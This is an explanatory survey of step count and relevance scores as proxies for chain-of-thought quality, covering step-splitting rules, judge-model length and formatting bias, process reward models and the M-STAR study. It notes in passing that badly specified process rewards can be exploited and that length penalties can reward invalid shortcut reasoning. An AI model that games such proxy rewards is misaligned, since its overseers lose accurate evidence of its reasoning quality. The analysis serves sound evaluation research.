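# Step count and relevance as measures of chain-of-thought quality, and the risk of rewarding shorter reasoning

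## Steps, relevance and quality in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a large language model writes out before, or along with, its answer to a question. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the usual theoretical reason why this helps. A single pass through the network performs a fixed depth of computation, whereas written steps let the amount of work grow with the problem.

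A model can reach the same answer through a short chain or a long one. Early chains went more or less directly from question to answer. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the longer chains introduced with models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in which the model tries alternatives, goes back over earlier steps and corrects them. The survey cites some studies that found accuracy rises with length up to a threshold and then falls, a pattern researchers call overthinking, and others that found no significant correlation between length and accuracy.

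Long chains of thought take more compute to produce, so it would be convenient if shorter ones were also better. Researchers often use step count and relevance score as signs of a better response. Step count is the number of reasoning steps in the response, and relevance score is a rating of how directly the response, or each of its steps, bears on the question. Both are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for quality.

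Counting steps requires a rule for dividing the text. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, list the common ones: split at each sentence, split at each blank line, or prompt a language model to mark the boundaries. They warn that step size depends heavily on the format of the model's training data, so the same argument can count as three steps from one model and six from another. Step count is therefore related to length in tokens but not identical to it.

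### Scoring a response

The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with a process reward, which adds up a score for every step. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure. Process rewards do, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

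Step scores usually come from a model trained to produce them, called a process reward model (PRM). In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM learned to predict the labels. A PRM scores each step in a chain, and an aggregation rule combines the scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the minimum score, the mean score or the score of the last step.

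A judge model needs no such training. It is a strong general model prompted with instructions on what to rate. With one prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), the judge receives a problem, its correct answer and the numbered steps of a solution, and has to give each step one number for validity and another for redundancy.

Whatever its source, a score can be used for selection or training. In selection, researchers sample many responses, score them all and keep the best, a method called best-of-*N*. Lightman and colleagues used scores only in this way and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. In training, the score serves as a reward, and the model's parameters are adjusted to earn more of it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used reward models for both purposes in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

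A flawed scorer that only selects among responses can at worst pick a bad one that the model would have written anyway. If the scorer is used in training, however, the model can learn to write more of what the scorer overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this risk when a PRM's output serves directly as the reward.

Much current training on reasoning problems is group-relative. In the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one question, and each response receives a reward *r*. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in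 *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Three answers about pens

Suppose that pens cost $2 for 3, and the question is what 12 pens cost.

- Response A has two steps. Twelve pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups of three. At $2 a group, they cost 4 × 2 = $8.
- Response B has five. Three pens cost $2. Twelve pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups of three. Twelve is also called a dozen. Four groups at $2 each come to 4 × 2 = 8 dollars. So 12 pens cost $8.
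- Response C has one: 12 − 4 = 8, so $8.

All three answers are right. Every step in B is true, though the first only restates the question and the third has nothing to do with the price. C, however, subtracts 4 from the number of pens, calls the result dollars and never uses the price. If the pens cost $5 for 3, the same subtraction would still give 8, even though the right answer would be $20. A reader could justify the subtraction by charging $1 per pen and taking $1 off each group of three, which does give $8, but C doesn't include that argument.

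| Response | Steps | Final answer | Validity of steps | Waste | For a reader who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Correct | Both valid | None | Easy to confirm |
| B | 5 | Correct | All valid | Two steps | Easy to confirm, slower to read |
| C | 1 | Correct | Invalid | Nothing to trim | Reader must supply the argument |

### Four things that quality can mean

The table's columns correspond to four meanings of "quality", and people who call one response better than another do not always say which they mean.

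The correctness of a final answer is the easiest property to check, since it only requires comparing the answer with a reference. It is harder to check that each step is valid, meaning that it contains no error. For a calculation, this means that the arithmetic is right and that the operation follows from the question and the previous steps. Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer correctness and step validity separately on grade-school word problems. When a model trained only on final answers got the answer right, human annotators still found at least one mistake in its steps 19.8% of the time. The rate was 3.4% for the study's best system, which also learned from human-written solutions and a reward model.

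Recent estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. Xie and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 194 of 388 correct solutions sampled from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid chains with correct answers on olympiad-level problems. In contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, almost never came with invalid reasoning. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes a bad argument unlikely to reach the correct one. When they instead asked models to pick the better of two texts, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from the first half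 of 2025.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Xie and colleagues count a chain as flawed if any step is wrong, which presumably includes slips that the model later repaired, and difficulty seems to matter too. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested difficulty directly, using synthetic problems for which a program can check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid chains with no superfluous steps. On the hardest problems of the kind seen in training, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid chain; on much harder problems, 31.6% did. More than half of those invalid chains passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Response C has the same fault, since its calculation, 12 − 4 = 8, is correct but uses the wrong quantities. Percentages from models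 this small are weak evidence about large systems, but the increase with difficulty is consistent with the olympiad figure.

Having no wasted steps is another separate quality. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) defines a redundant step as one that is valid but does not help to solve the problem, and scores validity and redundancy separately. An evaluator trained to recognise errors may miss redundancy altogether. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted duplicated, paraphrased, over-divided, circular and irrelevant steps into correct solutions, much as B pads out A. A 7-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics retained about 97% of both the duplicates and the irrelevant steps.

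Lee and Yu also show why the number of steps is a poor measure of waste. They compressed chains by merging or removing steps that added little, which cut the step count by 54% and lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half the steps at random left a similar number of steps but lowered accuracy to 66.7%.

A chain with no unnecessary steps can still be invalid. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set, 93.8% of the chains computed nothing unnecessary, but only 39.7% of the problems received both a correct answer and a valid chain. The lack of unnecessary steps was largely a result of training, since a model that the researchers trained on padded chains produced padded chains itself.

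Which steps count as redundant also depends on who has to solve the problem without them. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) defines redundancy as the largest share of steps that one can cut from the end of a chain while the model still gives the correct answer. A current model could probably work out the price of the pens with its reasoning cut off after the first step, which would make half of A redundant for the model, although a child learning division would need all of it.

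Quality can also mean usefulness to a reader who checks the work, such as a student, a supervisor or another model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides this into legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains every step the person would need to reach the same answer. A legible chain can still be wrong, and a concise one can still be unhelpful. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains with little redundancy that gave little help to weaker models reading them, while Kimi-K2 wrote more thorough and more redundant ones.

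Brevity and usefulness conflict most plainly in checking steps. If A went on to confirm its result by dividing $8 by 4 groups to recover the price of $2, a judge following the prompt in *ATTNPO* (2026) would usually label that step redundant, because the reasoning was already correct. Someone marking the work might still find it useful.

None of the four meanings covers whether the chain is a true record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, and a valid chain can lack it.

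### The gap that an outcome reward leaves

Suppose A, B and C are in one training group with a fourth response, D, which multiplies 12 by 2 and answers $24. An outcome reward gives the four responses 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A, B and C each receive an advantage of about +0.58 and D receives about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces C's subtraction with the same advantage as A's division. In the sample that Xie and colleagues examined, 18.2% of the steps in correct-answer responses were wrong, and an outcome reward would have rewarded them. It would also have penalized the 49.9% of steps in wrong-answer responses that were correct.

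Scoring each step is the direct remedy, but it takes human labels or a trained PRM, and a PRM can be wrong. Step count and relevance are much easier to measure. A few lines of code can count steps by the blank lines between them, and one prompt to a judge model yields a relevance score. The M-STAR study used both measures to describe the responses that its reward model ranked higher. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) makes relevance part of a training reward, alongside coherence and whether the steps support the answer, because a model can reach the right answer through a flawed chain.

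The pens example shows how little of the gap the two proxies may fill. C passes an answer check and ranks first by step count, ahead of A. It may well pass on relevance too, since it uses a number from the question and states a price. Only B does badly on these measures, although it contains no mistake.

### Three questions for the evidence

"Better responses have fewer steps" could be any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

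We can test whether good responses tend to be short by sampling responses and comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect ones. A correlation between brevity and correctness would not show that brevity improves responses, because easy questions tend to get short, correct responses, and a model that has made a mistake in its reasoning may write for longer.

To test whether shortening a response improves it, someone has to change its length and hold the rest steady. Removing B's restatement and its remark about dozens improves the response, at least for a reader in a hurry. Removing A's first step also lowers the step count, but it leaves the 4 in the second step unexplained.

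Only a training run can show what happens when shortness is rewarded, because the responses change as the model learns. Suppose A, B and C form a group of their own. All three are correct, so the outcome reward gives each an advantage of zero. If the designers add a length penalty, however small, it alone decides the ranking, giving C the largest advantage, A a smaller positive one, and B a negative one.

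## Measuring steps and relevance with a model as judge

The length penalty in the pens example ranked C first, A second and B last because they had one, two and five steps respectively. Those counts treat every sentence as a step, which *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) describes as the convention. Other researchers divide the text differently, and the ranking depends on the method they use.

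### Marking off the steps

Splitting at blank lines can produce very long lists of steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split responses from the Qwen3 models this way. These models have an optional thinking mode that produces a long chain of thought before the answer. The responses had dozens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred, with thinking mode off, and hundreds, sometimes more than a thousand, with it on.

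Counting steps by blank lines measures layout, though. If A, B and C are each a single paragraph, each has one step, and a penalty on step count is the same for all three. If the model then puts a blank line between A's two sentences, A has two steps and B still has one.

A model can do the splitting instead. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, a benchmark of questions about images, prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each response as a list of steps with one conclusion each. When asked how many puppies in two photographs were sticking out their tongues, the model QVQ-72B answered in about 30 sentences, which GPT-4o reduced to 11 steps. This method ignores layout but requires judgement. C has one conclusion or two, depending on whether the splitter separates "12 − 4 = 8" from "so $8". B has five steps, or four if the splitter merges its two statements of the price, as the prompt's ban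 on duplicate content suggests it should.

| Splitting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Blank lines, every response in one paragraph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blank lines, with a break between A's sentences only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One conclusion or fact per step, split by a model | 2 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |

The prompt also limits the list to 40 steps. This matters little for the scores that Jiang and colleagues compute, because they are proportions. But using the prompt to count steps would cap the count for long responses at 40 and lose most of the variation that Du and colleagues found.

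### Total steps and useful steps

Even a consistent count includes steps that don't advance the argument. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) separately counted "effective" steps, which are logically valid and relevant to the final conclusion. They gave ten models the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* papers, along with statements from the abstracts of the work cited there. Each model had to present the paper's argument as a tree of inferences and label each one as deduction, induction or abduction (inference to an explanation). Three judge models then voted on whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and their joint verdicts matched human annotations more than 88% of the time.

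| Model | Total steps per tree | Effective steps | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4 | 5.8 | 47% |
| o3 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 20.1 | 4.9 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 1.2 | 13% |

Grok-4 took 20.1 steps to produce 4.9 effective ones, while o3 produced the same number in 11.7. Li and colleagues conclude that longer chains are not necessarily better, but their figures are no reason to prefer short ones either. The four models, out of ten, that averaged fewer than ten steps per tree also had the fewest effective steps. Ranking the models by brevity would have put Claude Sonnet 4 first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth.

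These trees are only a rough guide to chains of thought, since each model was reconstructing someone else's argument rather than solving a problem. Some of the ineffective steps are presumably formatting errors, because a step with an invalid combination of labels failed automatically. Such errors remained common even after Li and colleagues revised the prompt.

Researchers can also use step count without treating it as a measure of quality. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measure how further training changes a model's abilities and habits. For two reasoning benchmarks, they list the number of steps beside accuracy and a rating of reasoning quality, so a reader can see whether a fall in steps came with a loss of accuracy. They caution that not every change is harmful.

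### What a relevance score measures

The simplest way to score relevance is to give a judge model the question and the response and ask for one number, say from 1 to 10. C would probably do well, although a judge that worked through the subtraction might mark it down. A middling score would not show whether the problem was stray text, bad logic or both. The relevance scores in the M-STAR study, which the next section covers, also came from a judge model.

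Jiang and colleagues instead score each step and tell the judge to ignore correctness. A step is relevant if most of its content (75%, in their prompt) works towards a solution. A step with a logical fallacy or a factual mistake still counts as relevant if it attempts an answer. A step that restates the question or repeats an earlier relevant step also counts. A and C therefore get full marks. B gets four out of five because its remark about dozens is irrelevant.

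To bring out differences between models, Jiang and colleagues rescale the raw share of relevant steps, *r*, as follows:

relevance rate = (*r* − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)

A and C have *r* = 1, so they score 1, or 100%. B has *r* = 0.8, so it scores 0. One harmless remark thus produces the largest possible gap in scores, while the invalid subtraction does not lower the score at all.

With the rescaling undone, the share of relevant steps ranged only from about 96% to 99% across the 14 models in the study, all from early 2025 or before. These small differences did not follow accuracy. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest relevance rate and answered 30.3% of the reasoning questions correctly, while QVQ-72B had the third-lowest rate and answered 41.0% correctly. This shows that relevance is a poor way to rank models by ability, but it is not evidence that irrelevant text helps, because QVQ-72B is about nine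 times larger.

Another approach is to have a classifier or judge model estimate whether one text follows from another, a relation called textual entailment. The result for C depends on which two texts are compared. The question implies a price of $8, so C's final answer should pass when tested against the question. The step itself should fail the same test, because nothing in the question implies that one should subtract 4 from 12.

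Jiang and colleagues find gaps by having human annotators list the key steps of a solution and a judge check whether the response contains or directly entails each one. If the key steps for the pens are "four groups" and "$8", C covers one of the two. A separate check on whether the response's own steps are right could miss C's fault, because its prompt instructs the judge to compare a step's conclusion with the reference solution first and consider the step's logic only if the two don't match. C's conclusion of $8 matches.

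Many rubrics combine relevance with another quality. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o-mini rate a response's utility from 1 to 5, based on whether each step contributes to the solution and is calculated correctly. C deserves a low rating because its subtraction contributes nothing, but the judge also receives the correct answer and might be lenient with a response that reaches it by correct arithmetic. In practice, utility was hard to tell apart from logic. The ratings for utility, coherence and faithfulness had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

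Rubrics can also tie relevance to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a rubric that scores relevance alongside accuracy, clarity, completeness and depth of reasoning. The completeness and depth criteria would lower C's score and probably favour longer answers in general. A rubric that asks for conciseness would favour shorter ones, and a later section covers training runs that use the score from such a rubric as a reward.

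Whatever the rubric, relevance and brevity can also rise together when a model is already confident of its answer. Wan and colleagues used the spread of a model's probabilities over the answer options to estimate how sure it was before it wrote any reasoning. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, on commonsense questions. When the model was surer, its chains were shorter and kept more closely to explaining the question or the chosen answer, with fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model had initially favoured. Some of those answers were wrong, and the model rarely corrected them. A short, highly relevant chain may therefore be a sign of the model's confidence, even when its answer is wrong.

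### Judges that prefer longer or shorter text

A judge model may prefer shorter or longer text regardless of its instructions. Soumik tested five judges for this preference, using whole answers to general questions rather than chains of thought. Each judge compared two answers and chose one or declared a tie.

The expansion test used 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded versions and was told to elaborate without adding new facts. A fair judge would call a tie or slightly favour the original. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

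| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

In the truncation test, Soumik took 25 complete answers and cut each to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. Both tests are needed because a judge that always chose the longer text would score perfectly on the truncation test, and only the expansion test would reveal its bias.

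Soumik interprets the results as a split between judges that favor longer answers regardless of quality and judges that respond to quality. The evidence for the first group is strong, since a score of +0.44 means a margin of 22 pairs out of 50. The evidence that any judge favors shorter answers is weaker, because Claude Sonnet 4's score reflects a margin of only six pairs, which may well be chance. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores probably don't apply to current models. It isn't safe to assume the direction of a judge's bias. None of the debiasing strategies Soumik tried, such as swapping the order of the answers or asking the judge to reason first, reduced the bias in every model.

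Formatting had a larger effect than length. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges favoured the one in Markdown (headings, bullet points and so on) over plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators shown 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time. Markdown usually adds blank lines, which raise the step count under the blank-line rule. A judge's quality scores could therefore rise with step count purely because of layout.

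### Judged importance and actual effect

All the scores above come from reading the text. Du and colleagues tested whether reading can reveal which steps changed the outcome.

They first had to measure a step's effect. They cut a response off just before the step and had the same model continue from there 50 times, recording how often it reached the response's original final answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. If *V* is the share of continuations that reach that answer, then:

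effect of a step = *V* after the step − *V* before the step

Du and colleagues call this the step's advantage, a standard term in reinforcement learning. It compares one step with the average way of continuing from the same point, whereas the advantage in GRPO compares whole responses with one another.

Suppose a weak model reaches $8 in 25 of 50 continuations when given only the pens question, and in 45 of 50 when also given A's first step, the division into four groups. The step's effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If a stronger model reaches $8 every time from the question alone, the same step has an effect of zero, even though the written solution makes no sense without it. Du and colleagues accept this because their measure covers only a step's influence on one model's answer.

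Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate of *V*. When *V* is near one half, the standard error is about 0.07 for a single estimate and about 0.1 for the difference between two. A response with hundreds of steps would show many jumps of that size by chance. The researchers therefore modelled *V* across a response as a series of flat stretches and searched for the points where it shifted. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it moved *V* by more than 0.1, up or down.

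They applied the method to 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses per problem from each of three small Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with thinking off. They also ran a smaller set on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking on. Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in the main test set for that model with thinking off and an even smaller share with thinking on.

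Steps that look alike can differ greatly in effect. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake. The first time, it proposed rechecking the problem's set-up, and *V* did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, and *V* rose from about 52% to 94%. In correct responses written with thinking off, self-checks and statements of uncertainty were most often the consequential steps, although there were few of them. A judge looking for redundancy might well remove such steps.

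Many correct responses had no turning point. With thinking on, 61% of responses had a better-than-even chance of reaching the right answer from the first step to the last, compared with 24% with thinking off. Later steps in these responses could do little to improve the result, even if they were relevant.

Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the effect of every step from −1 to 1. They scored each judge by how well its ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of consequential steps, here about 0.02. Because the labels were estimates, even ratings that matched the true effects exactly would score below 1. To find a realistic ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict labels computed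 from the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6.

The best judge beat chance but scored only a ninth of the ceiling on the main test set and a sixth on a second set, the AMC 23 competition problems. The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using responses whose step effects they had already measured. This helped, but the results depended heavily on whether the response was correct.

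| Results over both test sets | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling for the ranking score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps | 55–72% | 8–29% |
| Ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 56–72% |

The critics were fairly good at finding the step that led to a wrong answer but poor at finding what led to a right one. Du and colleagues suggest that part of the success on incorrect responses came easily, because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer. The weakness on correct responses matters more here, because step count and relevance have the most influence when several responses are already correct and the outcome reward can't separate them.

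The evidence is limited because all the judges and critics came from one model family, and the figures above concern responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Judges without fine-tuning improved with size, so a frontier model might do better. But the critics hardly improved with size, which suggests that much of the missing information isn't in the text. A relevance judge has a different task from these judges, so it could do that task well and still not show how much each step contributed to the answer.

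### Checks against people and final answers

Researchers can also compare a judge's ratings with human ones. Pathak and colleagues collected 500 labels from ten annotators in a blind study. The judge's ratings were within one point of the human ratings 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation is better evidence that the judge and the annotators were responding to similar things, because on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that always answered 3 would be within a point of every human rating from 2 to 4. But the correlation can't validate relevance on its own, because utility closely followed coherence and faithfulness.

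Pathak and colleagues also compared their ratings with the scores of a PRM. The rank correlation was 0.15 across all the reasoning they sampled, but 0.78 across just the responses in which the model had been most confident. Agreement between two automated scorers can therefore depend heavily on which responses are compared.

Comparing a judge's scores with final answers takes less work, but it can mislead if the judge already has the answer. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model must find the best explanation for some evidence. One judge model split each chain of thought into steps, and another marked the steps that helped. The helpful share averaged 0.72 in correct responses and 0.19 in incorrect ones, but helpfulness was judged relative to the reference answer, so, as Salimi and colleagues point out, the gap partly restates correctness.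 Measures that did not depend on the reference differed much less between correct and incorrect responses. The score for useless steps was 0.55 against 0.61, and the score for coverage of the evidence was 0.72 against 0.61. The researchers read random samples of the judge's output and revised its prompts, but they did not evaluate the judge systematically.

There is still a case for giving the judge the answer. Jiang and colleagues argue that a judge can't reasonably assess the reasoning on a question it can't solve unless it has a reference solution. That seems right for judging validity, but relevance takes less expertise to judge, and once the judge has seen the answer, a correlation between its relevance scores and correctness means very little.

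### How to validate the judge

Anyone who wants to use step count or relevance as evidence about quality could test the measurement first, roughly as follows.

1. Choose the splitting rule before looking at any results, and strip the formatting from responses before the judge reads them. Then repeat the count with a second rule. If the ranking changes, as it did for A, B and C, the finding is about the rule.

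2. Hide from the judge which model wrote each response and what reward it received. For relevance scores, hide the reference answer too. If the judge compares pairs, present each pair in both orders.

3. Add padded copies of some responses, much as B pads out A, and decide in advance how the score ought to react. Under the rule in MME-CoT, a repeated step is still relevant and only off-topic padding should lower the score. Fifty pairs are enough to reveal a strong preference for length, but not a weak one.

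4. Add truncated copies that lack a necessary step, such as A without its division. A quality score should fall. A relevance score may not, because everything that remains is on topic, and in that case it can't serve as a check for gaps.

5. Include steps that are on topic and wrong, such as C's subtraction, or a version of A with 12 ÷ 3 = 5. If the relevance score stays high, it measures topic alone and needs a separate validity score beside it. If it falls, it already contains some judgement of correctness, and the write-up should say so.

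6. Run a second judge from a different model family, since the preference for length varied between families in Soumik's test. Where possible, compare changes and not absolute scores. Thede and colleagues found that ten judge models gave very similar estimates of how much a model had changed from its starting point, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

7. Have at least two people label a sample of steps, and report how well they agree with each other as well as with the judge. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly every step is relevant. If people mark 97 steps in 100 as relevant, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time and finds none of the irrelevant steps. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, would give that judge zero. Report the results for correct and incorrect responses separately, because the critics that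 Du and colleagues trained did far worse on the correct ones.

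## What a reward model's chosen responses look like

Researchers can also use step count and relevance scores to describe what a reward model selects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* for M-STAR, a method of training models to answer questions about images such as charts and geometry diagrams. They found that the responses a PRM ranked highest had fewer steps and stayed closer to the question, and they took this as a sign that the PRM recognised good reasoning. The finding is plausible, but there are other explanations for it. One is the way step scores are combined into a score for the whole response.

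### How M-STAR chooses its training data

In M-STAR, a model learns from its own responses. It answers each training question 16 times, the researchers discard every response with a wrong final answer, and the model trains on some or all of the rest. Then the cycle repeats with the updated model. Most experiments used MiniCPM-V-2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

A PRM decides which of the correct responses to keep. To train it, Liu and colleagues collected 50,000 responses, half of them correct, and had a version of the model complete each response from the end of every step. Each step's label was the share of these completions that reached the right answer. This is close to the value *V* that Du and colleagues estimated, but the labels are noisier because they use 8 or 16 completions (the main text and the appendix differ) instead of 50. When the true share is one half, 16 completions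 give a standard error of about 0.125.

The PRM's score for a response is the minimum of its step scores.

Liu and colleagues trained the model with several selection rules. They tested each version on 750 questions from the same collection as the training data, and on MathVista, a separate benchmark of visual mathematics.

| Correct responses kept for each question | In-domain accuracy | MathVista accuracy |
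|---|---|---|
| All of them, no PRM | 43.1% | 57.2% |
| Two at random | 41.0% | 55.5% |
| Those with a PRM score above 0.2 | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| PRM's top one | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| PRM's top two | 45.3% | 59.2% |
| PRM's top four | 44.0% | 58.4% |

The fairest comparison is between keeping the PRM's top two responses and keeping two chosen at random, because both rules keep the same number. The PRM's choices raised accuracy by 4.3 points in-domain and 3.7 points on MathVista. The gain over keeping every correct response was about 2 points on each test, or roughly 16 more correct answers on the 750 in-domain questions. On smaller models, the PRM raised MathVista accuracy from 51.1% to 53.2% for Phi-3.5-Vision (4 billion parameters) but only from 48.4% to 48.8% for InternVL2-2B.

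Two random correct responses per question did worse than all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that some correct responses are "noisy" and that random selection may increase their share. This could happen because a limit of two per question gives hard questions more weight, and lucky guesses presumably make up more of the correct answers to those. Within a single question, random selection doesn't change the share of noisy responses on average.

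### What the top two had in common

The PRM was poor at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues used it to pick final answers to 250 validation questions, either by taking the highest-scoring response (best-of-*N*) or by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of responses that give the same answer. With fewer than 16 responses per question, both methods were less accurate than majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no PRM.

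To find out how such a weak verifier could still improve training, the researchers looked at what it selected. They sampled 16 responses to each validation question from the model as it was before the first training cycle, discarded the wrong ones, and compared the PRM's top two with the other correct responses. They read some examples at random and found irrelevant steps but no incorrect ones. They therefore counted the steps, splitting at blank lines, and asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 10 how directly each solution related to the question. They call this relevance score "relativity".

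On average, the top two responses had fewer steps and higher relevance scores than the rest. Liu and colleagues conclude that the PRM is precise in recognising "genuinely high-quality responses" and ranks correct responses well, even though it fails as a verifier.

### Other explanations

Every response in this comparison had the right answer, so the result can't show whether short responses are more often correct. In the pens example, this would mean comparing A with B and C and leaving out D, which answered $24.

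The result doesn't show that the shorter responses had sounder steps either. Someone who informally reads 20 responses and finds no errors can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 14% of responses contain one. Xie and colleagues found a wrong step in half of the correct solutions they checked, although they used a different model and problems without images. Liu and colleagues write, in a footnote about another metric, that "there is no reliable method to score the quality of the thought processes". If so, step count and relevance can describe the responses the PRM selected but can't confirm that it selected for quality.

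The two measures also overlap, because the prompt told GPT-4o to consider every step, and a response with more steps has more chances to include an irrelevant one. A rule that favoured short responses for any reason would probably also raise the average relevance score.

Some PRMs learn to penalise irrelevance directly. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label the steps for their PRM, and their prompt classed off-topic steps as bad but redundant ones as acceptable. M-STAR's labels came from completions, so an irrelevant step would get a low label only if it made the model less likely to finish correctly, and B's remark about dozens probably wouldn't have that effect.

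The training results are better evidence for the PRM, since the model learned more from the top two responses than from a random two. But they don't show that brevity helped, because there is no comparison run trained on the two shortest correct responses to each question. If such a run also reached 45.3% and 59.2%, a program that counts blank lines could replace the PRM. If it did no better than random selection, brevity would be a by-product of something else the PRM rewards. A later section covers experiments that fine-tune models on short chains.

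M-STAR's starting point may also have made short responses unusually useful. MiniCPM-V-2.5 tended to answer without reasoning, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 100,000 of its own solutions, which it wrote after they showed it the correct answers and asked for a "comprehensive breakdown" of its analysis. A model newly trained to write this way probably pads its responses, and padding is easiest to remove without harm. The step-count comparison covers only this early version of the model, so the top two responses may not have stayed shorter as training went on.

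If the averages pool all the questions, they may be biased in the opposite direction. An easy question can supply up to 14 responses to "the rest" but at most two to the top group. Easy questions tend to get short responses, so pooling would make the rest look shorter than they are for a typical question. The difference within a typical question would then be larger than the reported one.

### How the minimum favours short responses

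The low step counts may have a simpler explanation. M-STAR uses the minimum step score, and a response with more steps has more chances of a low score.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the PRM is useless and each step's score is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The minimum of *m* scores is above *x* only if every one of them is, which has probability (1 − *x*)ᵐ. The expected minimum is the area under that curve:

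expected minimum = ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)ᵐ d*x* = 1 / (*m* + 1)

A response with 4 steps therefore scores 0.20 on average, and one with 9 steps scores 0.10. The two responses have 13 step scores in total, and the response with the lowest one loses. Every step is equally likely to have the lowest score, so it falls in the longer response 9 times in 13. The 4-step response therefore wins 69% of the time, even though the scores contain no information.

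If a PRM scored steps at random, a response with *m* steps would beat one with *n* steps with probability *n* / (*m* + *n*). In the pens example, C would beat A two times in three, and A would beat B five times in seven. The PRM would therefore tend to rank C first, A second and B last, which is the same order a length penalty produces.

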